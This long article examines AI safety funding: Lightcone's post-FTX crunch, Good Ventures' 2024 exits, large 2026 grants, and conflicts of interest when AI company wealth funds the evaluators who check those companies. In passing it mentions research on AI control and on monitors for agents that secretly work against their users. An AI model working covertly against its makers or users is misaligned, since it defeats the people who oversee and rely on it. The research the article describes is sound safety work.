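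After FTX collapsed, Lightcone still owed $1 million a year in mortgage interest. It couldn't save much by dismissing recent recruits because it had added about one person a year to its core team, which still had only seven members in late 2024. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* puts Lightcone's peak income at over $7 million a year, a lot for a nonprofit of that size.

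Lightcone's budget shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Other grantees may have received money from SFF, whose recommendations more than doubled in 2023, although its totals don't show how much went to people whom FTX had left unpaid.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It expected its total giving to keep growing. It did not publish a list, but people in the affected fields said the cuts covered research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), the welfare of wild animals, shrimp and insects, and efforts to build the rationality community around LessWrong.

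A cut that is small for a funder can be very large for the recipients. Suppose a foundation that gives $500 million a year cuts 4%, or $20 million. If that money supplied 80% of the income of organisations with budgets of $2.5 million each, ten of them would be in the same position as the organisation in the table.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost a funder that had supported much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation agreed to support the group's insect research through 2026, but the group's other projects in these areas had no secure replacement funding.

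Lightcone lost its support in two stages. Open Philanthropy recommended a final $2.96 million over two years, most of it for LessWrong. This included a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, which Open Philanthropy had decided to stop supporting before the 2024 announcement. Then Good Ventures ruled out supporting the rest. By late 2024, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next twelve months. At that rate, its cash would last about 24 days.

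Habryka could not simply rely on SFF to make up the difference. Tallinn was withholding money, and SFF's strict conflict-of-interest rules had usually barred about half of its evaluators from recommending Lightcone. SFF did not mention these rules when it published its 2025 results, so Habryka's remark is useful evidence that they exist. It also shows that they disadvantage applicants with many friends in the field.

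### Two accounts of the exit

Dustin Moskovitz explained his reasons in a long public exchange with Habryka and others. He said he could spend more money, but his energy, attention and political influence were limited, and every kind of grant used some of them. People also held him responsible for whatever a grantee did later. In San Francisco, for example, critics blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because a group he had funded in 2019 later backed the man, though Moskovitz had not voted for him. Moskovitz also objected to paying for platforms that hosted people he loathed, and he thought the rationality community was too willing to accommodate them.

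He said repeatedly that he cared about his own responsibility for the results, and he thought the many readers who concluded that he was worried about bad publicity were taking too narrow a view. He had first tried to make exceptions grant by grant, but he couldn't predict which grants would cause trouble.

Habryka argued that Good Ventures was blacklisting a community, along with certain methods and conclusions, instead of judging each project by its effect on AI risk. He also thought the policy would cost the field money. In his view, Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb had become donors largely because of the strange, open-ended thinking that Good Ventures now refused to support. Moskovitz doubted this, and thought that a different approach might have attracted many more donors and that the movement had been growing less appealing to them.

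That disagreement is hard to settle, because nobody can count the donors LessWrong put off. Good Ventures' reason for dropping these areas matters more to grantees. Habryka guessed that Good Ventures thought the areas worthless and was citing limited capacity as a euphemism. Moskovitz replied that he generally considered them valuable in expectation, and later said he preferred to give up some of that value. Habryka also believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. If Moskovitz described his reasons accurately, Lightcone probably couldn't have kept its grant by doing better work.

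Pollock guesses that the exit resulted from the FTX scandal, and Moskovitz's comments lend this some support. He had hoped that FTX was the first of many large funders who would share responsibility for the field, but its collapse left him nearly alone. Outsiders also associated him with Bankman-Fried's worldview, although he had run a separate foundation. If this influenced him, the FTX bankruptcy harmed Lightcone a second time through his exit.

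Readers suggested ways to make such exits less harmful. One compared them with mass layoffs, where American employers must give more notice than for a single dismissal because many people in the same trade start looking for work at once. Similarly, grantees who lose a shared funder apply to the same few replacements. Others proposed that Good Ventures give a lump sum to an independent regranting body, which would make its own decisions for years. Moskovitz had once suggested this, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He might return to the idea if the field failed to find other large donors.

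On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and, case by case, a few smaller areas such as research on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a big change, because it now worked with more donors who could fund what Good Ventures would not. The announcement did not mention the rationality community. Two months later, Lightcone again appealed to the public in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025). Yet by July 2026 Moskovitz was planning to give through Lightcone Commons, which earns Lightcone a fee.

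### The large grants of 2026

As Coefficient Giving has grown, its staff have begun encouraging strong grantees to propose larger budgets, including more money for computing and higher salaries. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

| Recipient | Amount | Term | Per year | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Not stated | Unknown | A new organisation under Geoffrey Irving to expand rigorous alignment research |
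| Redwood Research | Over $70M | Two years | Over $35M | Expanding its technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Three years | About $23M | More benchmarks and data, and new programmes on the economics of AI |

The three grants total about $298 million, or 85% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The grant to Resolution is Coefficient Giving's largest ever in the field. Redwood is known for research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is working against its makers.

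Epoch's plan is the easiest to check. Coefficient Giving says that Epoch will roughly triple its capacity, and that the new $68 million grant is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. It therefore gave less than $34 million in that period, or under $8.5 million a year. The new grant provides at least 2.7 times as much per year, which is consistent with tripling in size if Epoch's other income grows too.

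The funder argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than the same amount in two years. It thinks transformative AI may be close, and it wants organisations to be ready for new donors, who may include employees of AI companies. If transformative AI is close or new donors do arrive, an organisation that waits for secure income may grow too late.

FTX also told grantees to think big. Coefficient Giving draws on a much older fortune and has paid nearly all the grants it approved, so a sudden default looks far less likely. It is more likely to change its priorities, as Good Ventures did in 2024. Its grant to Redwood is worth about as much per year as SFF recommended to all its grantees in 2025. If Coefficient Giving did not renew that grant, Redwood would probably have to shrink a great deal, whatever other donors thought of its research. A multi-year grant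 gives Redwood time to prepare, provided it doesn't commit all the money to staff and computers at once. MIRI is safer because last winter's gifts left it with enough money for more than three years of planned spending.

### Is money still the limit?

Coefficient Giving says a shortage of its own staff is the main thing stopping it from doing more. It also thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It makes these claims in a post advertising jobs at the foundation and its grantees, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but rough arithmetic supports the claim.

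Suppose each worker costs $500,000 a year, including computing, and each grant lasts two years. Coefficient Giving's commitments from 2024 and 2025 would support about 520 people at the end of 2025. If it commits $1 billion in 2026, its commitments from 2025 and 2026 would support about 1,350 people at the end of 2026. The field would need to fill about 830 more jobs in a year. MATS takes only around 100 scholars at a time, and a new graduate can't replace an experienced research director.

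Actual staff numbers will probably rise more slowly, because organisations can spend part of the money on computing and higher pay, or keep it in reserve. A yearly count of staff across the field would be a better test than this estimate. Growth varies widely between organisations. Lightcone added one person a year during a boom, and Forethought's expansion budget would take it from about thirteen staff to about sixteen. MATS grew from five fellows to its present size in a few years once it had money, which suggests that funding can relieve a shortage of people if some of it goes to training.

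Coefficient Giving also wants to attract people who already have the skills. It has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of ambitious new organisations, and thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting one.

When a funder has too few grantmakers, a small organisation with a sound plan can still be short of money, however much the funder has, because nobody has time to read its proposal. The Future Fund received more than 1,700 applications in three weeks in 2022 and funded 69, about 4%. Its staff found the open call less productive than they had expected, and postponed any further one until they had more capacity. They may have rejected so many because few were good, or because they couldn't examine them all properly. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so that it can concentrate on its most important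 bets.

Large grants to other organisations can make small ones poorer. By McAleese's rule of thumb, an organisation with ten researchers on $150,000 each spends about $3 million a year in total. If a richer organisation offers them $225,000 each, matching the offer costs another $750,000 a year and produces no additional research. If the small organisation can't pay, it loses researchers to another safety group, and the field has no more researchers than before.

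## Can money made in AI companies pay for work that checks them?

Coefficient Giving expects some of the field's next large donors to be people who work at AI companies. Much of the work they might fund could hurt their employers. An evaluator may find that a model is too dangerous to release, a researcher may show that a company's safety method fails, and a campaigner may persuade Congress to forbid the next model.

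Money made in AI companies can reach the people who check them as a grant from a company, a grant from a foundation that holds shares in one, or a gift from founders and staff. These donors differ enormously in how much they give and what they stand to lose.

### Grants from the companies

The companies' main joint programme for funding outside safety research is small, at a little over $10 million. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Some of the money came from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024, Observer reports.

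The fund's original terms, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, allowed research only on models that companies had already deployed. They excluded models used only inside a company and models about to be released, although a warning is most useful before release. The first grantees applied by invitation and worked on ways to test what models can do and how dangerous they are.

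In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a second group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5 million, or about $450,000 each. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists FAR.AI, several universities and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users. Another grantee, SecureBio, tests whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Earlier money from the fund helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a way to find out whether advanced models could help malicious people do dangerous virology. The test's results could embarrass any of the four companies, so their money has paid for at least some real checks.

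The companies benefit too. They get tests that they can run on their own models, and they can point to outside research when a government asks what they are doing about safety. They also have more control over the fund now. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing. The forum now runs the fund and plans to spend what is left on narrow research projects. A researcher who wants money from the fund to show that one of the four companies is behaving recklessly therefore has to apply to the companies' own industry body.

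OpenAI gave up more control when it contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, the British AI Security Institute's grant fund. The institute chooses the projects, which typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI promised not to influence the choice, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, and said outside teams could pursue ideas that didn't fit any one organisation's plans. The fund already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, as OpenAI pointed out, so the contribution mostly let the institute fund more of them.

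OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. It couldn't cancel a grant it objected to, but it could refuse to contribute again. The institute that runs the project also tests OpenAI's models before release, and the money gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But the British government funds the institute, so OpenAI's contribution is probably too small to matter much to it.

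Companies also support individual researchers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compares OpenAI's new fellowship with Anthropic's, which offers independent researchers money, mentors and computing power and usually leads to published work. Google, Microsoft and Meta run programmes that focus less on safety. A fellowship lets a young researcher do work that would otherwise require a job at a laboratory. It also lets the company assess people it may want to hire, and a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason not to embarrass the company.

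### Company money for other things

The larger company programmes mostly pay for work other than checking the companies themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to research on economic policy and another $150 million to a national fellowship for people early in their careers, according to Fortune (2026). Each sum is many times the size of the AI Safety Fund, but neither programme is meant to test whether Anthropic's models are safe. Anthropic also announced a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. This comes closer to checking the company, since the findings could reflect badly on its product.

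In August OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside policy projects to test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their politics are very different, which makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of buying one opinion. But OpenAI chose the subject, how society should adapt to advanced AI, and a think tank working on that question has less time to ask whether OpenAI should build advanced AI.

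In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour safety rules for AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts Public First with Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who want lighter regulation. The gift funded advocacy, so it doesn't belong in a total for safety research, but it shows that an AI company will sometimes pay to promote rules that would bind it.

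Those rules may also suit Anthropic, which has linked its support for the group to a policy debate in which it wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips. Such limits would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up with American ones. Anthropic may sincerely think the limits are necessary for safety, but its gift isn't evidence that it would fund support for rules that only hurt it.

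None of these sums is large for the giver. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September 2026, according to cash.ch's *Presse*, which cites The Information. Its gift to the Alignment Project was less than 0.01% of that. The companies could easily afford far more outside research, so the size of their programmes reflects how much of it they want.

### The OpenAI Foundation

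The OpenAI Foundation could outspend every other funder in the field. A new tax filing values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. That makes the foundation America's largest charity by assets. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

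OpenAI's nonprofit has quickly increased its giving from almost nothing. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including a $950,000 research grant to the University of California, Berkeley, for work on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to local community organisations, so hardly any can have gone to AI safety.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the next year, WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. By early December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times's reporting.

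Nobody outside the foundation can say how much of this is for AI safety. Its first grants in life sciences came to $100 million. Another $50 million went to 163 local nonprofits that provide services, arts or journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme closest to AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but he did not name the recipients. The programme covers defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. If the $130 million were split evenly across the four areas, model safety would get about $33 million.

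The foundation has also promised $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences together, without setting a deadline or specifying how much will go to each. At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take 25 years.

Zaremba wants the field to have independent institutions that evaluate whether models are safe. Any such institution would have to examine OpenAI's models while asking an OpenAI co-founder for money. If a damaging report took 1% off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it promised to give away in the whole year.

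The conflict is unusual because the foundation's board also controls the company. Bret Taylor chairs both. If the board wanted OpenAI to test a model more carefully, it could order the company to do so without making a grant. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as whether the nonprofit's wealth goes to charity. By that standard, the foundation could do more for safety through its control of the company than through its grants.

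Grants to outsiders are still useful, because the public can't see what the board asks for in private. Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. As an adviser to Open Philanthropy, he helped review MIRI's research in 2016, so he knows the field well. He can help judge both the grants and the company, but he can't make the foundation independent of OpenAI.

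### Anthropic's planned fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders agreed. The company debuted on the stock market the following month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make 5% worth $75 billion, more than seven times the assets of Good Ventures. Sultan and Shah explain in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half above a starting level, which Anthropic hadn't disclosed.

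If that level were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could take the fund's share of the company from 5% to 7%. Its stake would then more than double, from $75 billion to about $158 billion, while the company's value rose by only half. The people who run the fund would therefore have more reason than an ordinary shareholder to want Anthropic to grow.

The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. This is the reverse of OpenAI's arrangement, where a charity controls the company. Anthropic does have an unusual safeguard against its own shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a trust that Anthropic designed to commit itself to safety while it makes profits. The trust has a special class of shares that gives it a say in who sits on the board. That may make the board more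 willing to fund research that is awkward for the company, but an evaluator applying to the fund would still be asking for money from the company it evaluates.

It is unclear whether evaluators should apply to Anthropic's public benefit fund. Anthropic's examples of what the fund might do were large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers. Anthropic says its own safety research will stay in the business because it has commercial value as well as public benefits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The fund is meant to support other kinds of work. It could still pay for outside safety research, but Anthropic had published no budget, eligibility rules or timetable. The fund also cannot use its shares for lobbying or political contributions, so gifts like the one to Public First would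 have to come from elsewhere.

### Founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the IPO price in November 2026, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. Earlier in the year, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at $37.8 billion. Their value had roughly tripled by the IPO, and it could fall just as quickly. Anthropic's share price swung sharply in its first weeks on the market.

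Staff may have almost as much to give as the founders. About half of them pledge shares to charity through a programme in which Anthropic adds more. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, counting the new fund, the founders' pledges and this programme. The fund accounts for 5%, and the founders' $112 billion is about 7.5% of a $1.5 trillion company. That leaves about 7.5%, or about $110 billion, for staff pledges and the company's match. This estimate is very rough, because "roughly 20%" is rounded and each percentage point is worth $15 billion.

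Even one percent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Each founder and employee decides where to give, and nothing requires them to choose AI safety. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder would soon give to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children. Charities that fight poverty or help animals are preparing for the same money. Many employees sympathise with effective altruism, which also supports those causes. Nearly 30 of them registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

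Most of this money isn't available yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic did let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth in February 2026, but a charity that budgets for a large gift from an Anthropic employee this winter may still have to wait.

### Pledged, transferred and granted

The table separates what donors had promised, what they had transferred and what working charities had been awarded by late 2026. Headlines about AI philanthropy often blur these stages by reporting a promise of shares as if a charity already had the money.

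| Source | Pledged | Transferred | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10M | To the fund | Over $5M in the second round, plus an earlier round |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25B, with no deadline | It already holds a stake worth $167B | $1B approved in eight months, for all causes |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75B | Stockholders must approve first | No grants announced |
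| Anthropic's co-founders | $112B | No total published | No total published |
| Anthropic's staff and the match | Perhaps $110B | No total published | No total published |

A charity can spend only the money in the last column, and only after the funder has paid it. Reaching that point can take decades. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, said that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically once someone has it.

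Donor-advised funds can also hide who funds a charity. Some Anthropic employees will probably use them, since the company works with firms that provide them. When a fund gives to a charity, the public can see the gift but not whose account it came from. Observer reports that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife sent about two-thirds of its 2024 giving to a donor-advised fund. Public filings don't show where that money went next.

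### Would they pay their critics?

Critics predict that donors from AI companies will avoid funding anyone who threatens the industry. Transformer quotes an EA Forum user who expects these donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities whose aims fit their own interests. The article names MIRI, PauseAI and Evitable among the groups unlikely to receive much of this money. MIRI wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models.

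The simplest version of this prediction is about money and can be checked with rough arithmetic. Suppose a $10 million gift to a campaign adds one in 10,000 to the chance of a law that would halve an AI company's value. At that rate, $1 billion would add one percentage point. Nobody knows whether a real campaign would do as well, but the example shows how a donor's conflict of interest grows with the size of their stake in the company.

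| Shareholder | Stake in the company | Expected loss from the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $2M | $100 |
| Anthropic co-founder | $20B | $1M |
| Anthropic's planned fund | $75B | $3.75M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B | $8.35M |

An ordinary employee therefore has almost no financial reason to refuse, because their gift would barely affect the value of their own shares, even if they gave only to the company's fiercest opponents. A co-founder who keeps the pledge to give away 80% would personally bear only $200,000 of the $1 million loss, and the rest would come out of later gifts. For the OpenAI Foundation, however, the loss nearly doubles the cost of the grant.

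The larger obstacle is probably what staff believe. People who work at Anthropic have usually decided that the world is better off with Anthropic in it. They may think a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. A pause would also end the jobs of their friends at work. And if they plan to give most of their shares away, they can tell themselves that a higher share price means more money for charity. A donor like this could sincerely refuse to fund MIRI, with no thought of protecting a fortune, and MIRI would still go without the money.

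Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for measures that help companies do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics call that motivated reasoning, but someone who thought a slowdown impossible and still wanted to reduce the risk might reach the same conclusion. We can't tell from his job which explanation is right.

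### The charge against Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is a stronger claim than her complaint that funders avoid public campaigns for fear of losing influence. The accusation also matters for the coming gifts from AI company staff, because Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If staff let it choose for them, it will direct much more than Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

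The connections behind the charge are real. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky used to head Coefficient Giving, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, advised it on the 2016 grant to MIRI.

However, Coefficient Giving's wariness of blunt campaigners had already helped to keep its 2016 grant to MIRI small, five years before Anthropic existed. The same caution would make it reluctant to fund PauseAI US even if it had no connection to Anthropic. Elmore's charge could still be true, because Coefficient Giving could have both motives, but a refusal alone isn't good evidence for it.

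Transformer provides a small piece of evidence on the other side. Although Coefficient Giving is its main funder, Transformer published Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding. But a grantee that published no such accusations would be much harder to notice.

### What Moskovitz's gift shows

The best counterexample to the critics' prediction is the $10 million that Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor, gave MIRI in January 2026, one of the largest gifts MIRI has ever received.

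But he had probably already given up the profits. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally benefit from it. The gift therefore shows that an early investor will fund a critic after giving up his own financial interest, but not what people who still own shares, such as Anthropic's founders and staff, would do.

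The transfer also solves only part of the problem. The couple haven't named the nonprofit or said how much the stake is worth. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away will rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Anyone who advises it on grants faces the same temptation as the OpenAI Foundation, on a smaller scale. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would remove the temptation, but the nonprofit would miss out on any further rise in Anthropic's share price.

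Moskovitz also differs from most staff donors in that he doesn't work at Anthropic and had supported AI safety for years before it existed. A programmer who joined Anthropic in 2025 and gives to MIRI may have to explain the donation to colleagues.

No one can properly test the critics' prediction until spring 2027, when staff become free to give. Even then, a low total for PauseAI would prove little, since most donors who have never worked in AI don't fund it either. A fair test would compare Anthropic's staff with similar donors who own no AI shares, but gifts through donor-advised funds would make that hard.

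### Who may review Anthropic?

The conflict is most serious for organisations that test models or check a company's safety claims, because an evaluator's report is useful only if people believe the evaluator would have published the opposite result. A campaign group is open about what it wants, so readers can allow for that.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of its models, recommends that major companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims. The February 2026 version requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, as a possible reviewer. On LessWrong, Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, then raised the difficulty that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community socially and "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits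 that might review the company.

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $5 million, including $3 million in cash donations from Anthropic's employees. It owns no Anthropic shares and charges the company nothing, so it has no financial interest in the narrow sense. But if a harsh report led those donors to halve their giving, the evaluator would lose $1.5 million, or 30% of its budget. Its staff would know this before they wrote the report, so they could feel pressure to soften it even if no donor made a threat.

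A strict evaluator could refuse company money and still have this problem. The next table compares what different rules would catch.

| Connection to the company | Rule against holding its shares | Rule against money from the company | Rule against gifts from its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for the evaluation | No | Yes | No |
| The company makes a research grant through an industry fund | No | Only if the rule covers indirect grants | No |
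| An employee donates shares and the evaluator keeps them | Yes | No | Yes |
| An employee gives cash through a donor-advised fund | No | No | Only if the evaluator knows who gave |
| A grantmaker passes on an employee's money | No | No | Only if the grantmaker says where it came from |

Donated shares are the easiest case, because the evaluator can sell them on the day they arrive and then no longer gains when Anthropic's share price rises. Cash gifts are harder, because banning them completely would cut evaluators off from many of the people who understand their work best. A ban could also make evaluators more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which has its own connections to Anthropic.

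A limit may work better than a ban. If the evaluator in the example accepted no more than 10% of its budget from people who work at companies it reviews, losing half of those donors would cost it $250,000, which a modest reserve could cover. Donors could also commit money for several years, so that they couldn't withdraw it after a bad report. Another option is to have somebody with no stake in the company choose who receives the money, as the Alignment Project does. Any of these would be stronger if the evaluator published how much of its income came from people with shares in the companies it tests, since readers could then decide how far to trust a favourable result.

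## What can a small donor still add?

An evaluator that limits gifts from AI company staff has to find money elsewhere, and people with no stake in the industry could supply some of it. But they may reasonably ask whether their money is still needed. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, or $1,000 about every 32 seconds. Someone who gives $1,000 to one of its grantees may only save Coefficient Giving $1,000.

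### When one gift displaces another

Displacement happens when a gift to an organisation leads another donor to give it less. Effective altruists often call this "funging", from "fungible". How much displacement matters depends on how the large funder sets its grants, as three invented examples illustrate.

A forecasting institute needs $2 million a year. A large funder waits to see what everybody else gives and pays the rest. If the others give $500,000, the funder pays $1.5 million. If somebody adds $1,000, the funder pays $1,499,000, so the institute still has $2 million and the funder has $1,000 more for its other grants.

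A campaign group spends $300,000 a year, and the large funder won't support it. A $1,000 gift leaves the group $1,000 better off, enough to run it for a little over a day.

A training programme receives a dollar from the large funder for each dollar it raises elsewhere, up to a limit it hasn't reached. A $1,000 gift brings it $2,000, but the funder has $1,000 less for everything else.

The value of each gift in the table is based on the assumption that all three organisations do equal good per dollar. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about how good the funder's other grants are by comparison.

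| | Organisation gains | Funder's other grants | Value if those are 80% as good | Value if those are 10% as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting institute | $0 | $1,000 more | $800 | $100 |
| Campaign group | $1,000 | No change | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Training programme | $2,000 | $1,000 less | $1,200 | $1,900 |

A donor who broadly trusts the large funder therefore loses little to displacement. If the campaign group were half as good as the institute, the displaced gift would still be better, at $800 against $500. Displacement is much worse for donors who disagree with the funder, because they have in effect given to its other grantees. The $800 also assumes that the funder spends the money soon. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff, so an extra $1,000 might sit in an account for years.

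In practice, a large funder may offset only part of another donor's gift. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a case from 2014, when a donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total. If it counted the donor's million towards that target, it would direct less money to SCI itself, and the total would stay at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the total would have reached $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, so half of the gift replaced money that SCI would have received anyway. The donor knew this and agreed to it, but someone giving $1,000 would probably never find out if their gift had the same effect.

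A funder can reduce displacement by fixing its grant before small donors give. GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to finalise and announce grants before the giving season began, so that a gift in December would raise the charity's total. Even this works only for a while, because an unfilled gap may carry over into the next year, as Carl Shulman pointed out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016). If a funder pays half of whatever gap it finds each year, a $1,000 gift this year shrinks next year's gap by $1,000 and the funder's next grant by $500. The year after, the funder gives $250 less.

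Donors can ask the organisation whether their gift will lead any other funder to give less. The answer is most reliable when the large grant is for a fixed sum and has several years to run.

### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Displacement also gives wealthy donors a reason to wait for each other, as Lightcone Commons warned. In GiveWell's example, Alice and Bob would each cover a charity's whole shortfall if necessary, so each keeps quiet and hopes the other will pay.

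The delay harms the charity. Suppose it needs $400,000 to continue a project whose team costs $50,000 a month. If Alice and Bob wait three months, the charity either spends $150,000 of its reserves on a team it may have to dismiss, or lets the team go and recruits again when the money arrives. Meanwhile, its director has to reassure staff and write to other donors. Alice and Bob together save nothing, since one of them pays in the end. GiveWell suggested that they tell each other the truth and pay half each.

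Small donors can also hold back from a charity when they expect a large funder to fill the gap. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2016) on a conversation about donor coordination record the worry that people would eventually notice if Good Ventures filled whatever gaps they left, and might move their money to less effective charities. GiveWell also worried about publishing frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because each gift might then persuade somebody else to give less. Many AI safety appeals still display a running total. It may encourage people to help reach the target, as MIRI's donors seem to have done in the last days of 2025, or it may lead them to think that others will reach it without them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for these organisations.

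A large funder could end the waiting by paying for everything it likes. GiveWell thought a reputation for doing so would drive other donors away from the causes it supported. Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, a critique of that policy, replied that other donors added unusually little information in this case because most of them were following GiveWell's own recommendations. The same problem affects AI safety funders who increase a grant when an organisation attracts outside support. If 200 people give because they read the same newsletter, the funder has learned only one new opinion, the newsletter's.

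### Projects too new or small for a foundation

Individual donors are supposed to be good at finding projects before institutions do. This makes economic sense, because the value of the time spent applying for and assessing a grant is a larger share of a small grant than of a big one. An applicant to Coefficient Giving typically spends about 20 hours on the process. At $50 an hour, that costs $1,000, which is 5% of a $20,000 grant but only 0.05% of a $2 million one. A donor who has already worked with the applicant for two years can decide much faster.

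However, institutions have become better at funding new organisations and making grants quickly. Coefficient Giving now helps to start organisations and has approved a grant in as little as 12 days, while Manifund's regranters and SFF's speculators make quick, small grants. Early funding has also come from both individuals and institutions in the past. Individuals alone paid for MIRI's first years, but MATS got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy.

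Small donors might find more new projects if they stopped topping up established ones. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* argues that when a big funder deliberately leaves part of a top charity's budget unfilled, individuals who might otherwise support riskier new work give most of their money to fill the gap. It suggests that donors who prefer to follow the big funder could help fill that gap or give to a fund run by the same programme officers, while the rest look for something new.

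Nobody seems to have compared the results of individuals' early gifts with those of institutions' early grants. The best reason to expect individuals to do well is that some may know things grantmakers don't. A programmer who once shared an office with a promising researcher may have such knowledge, but someone who has only read the researcher's proposal on a website probably doesn't.

### Work that large funders avoid

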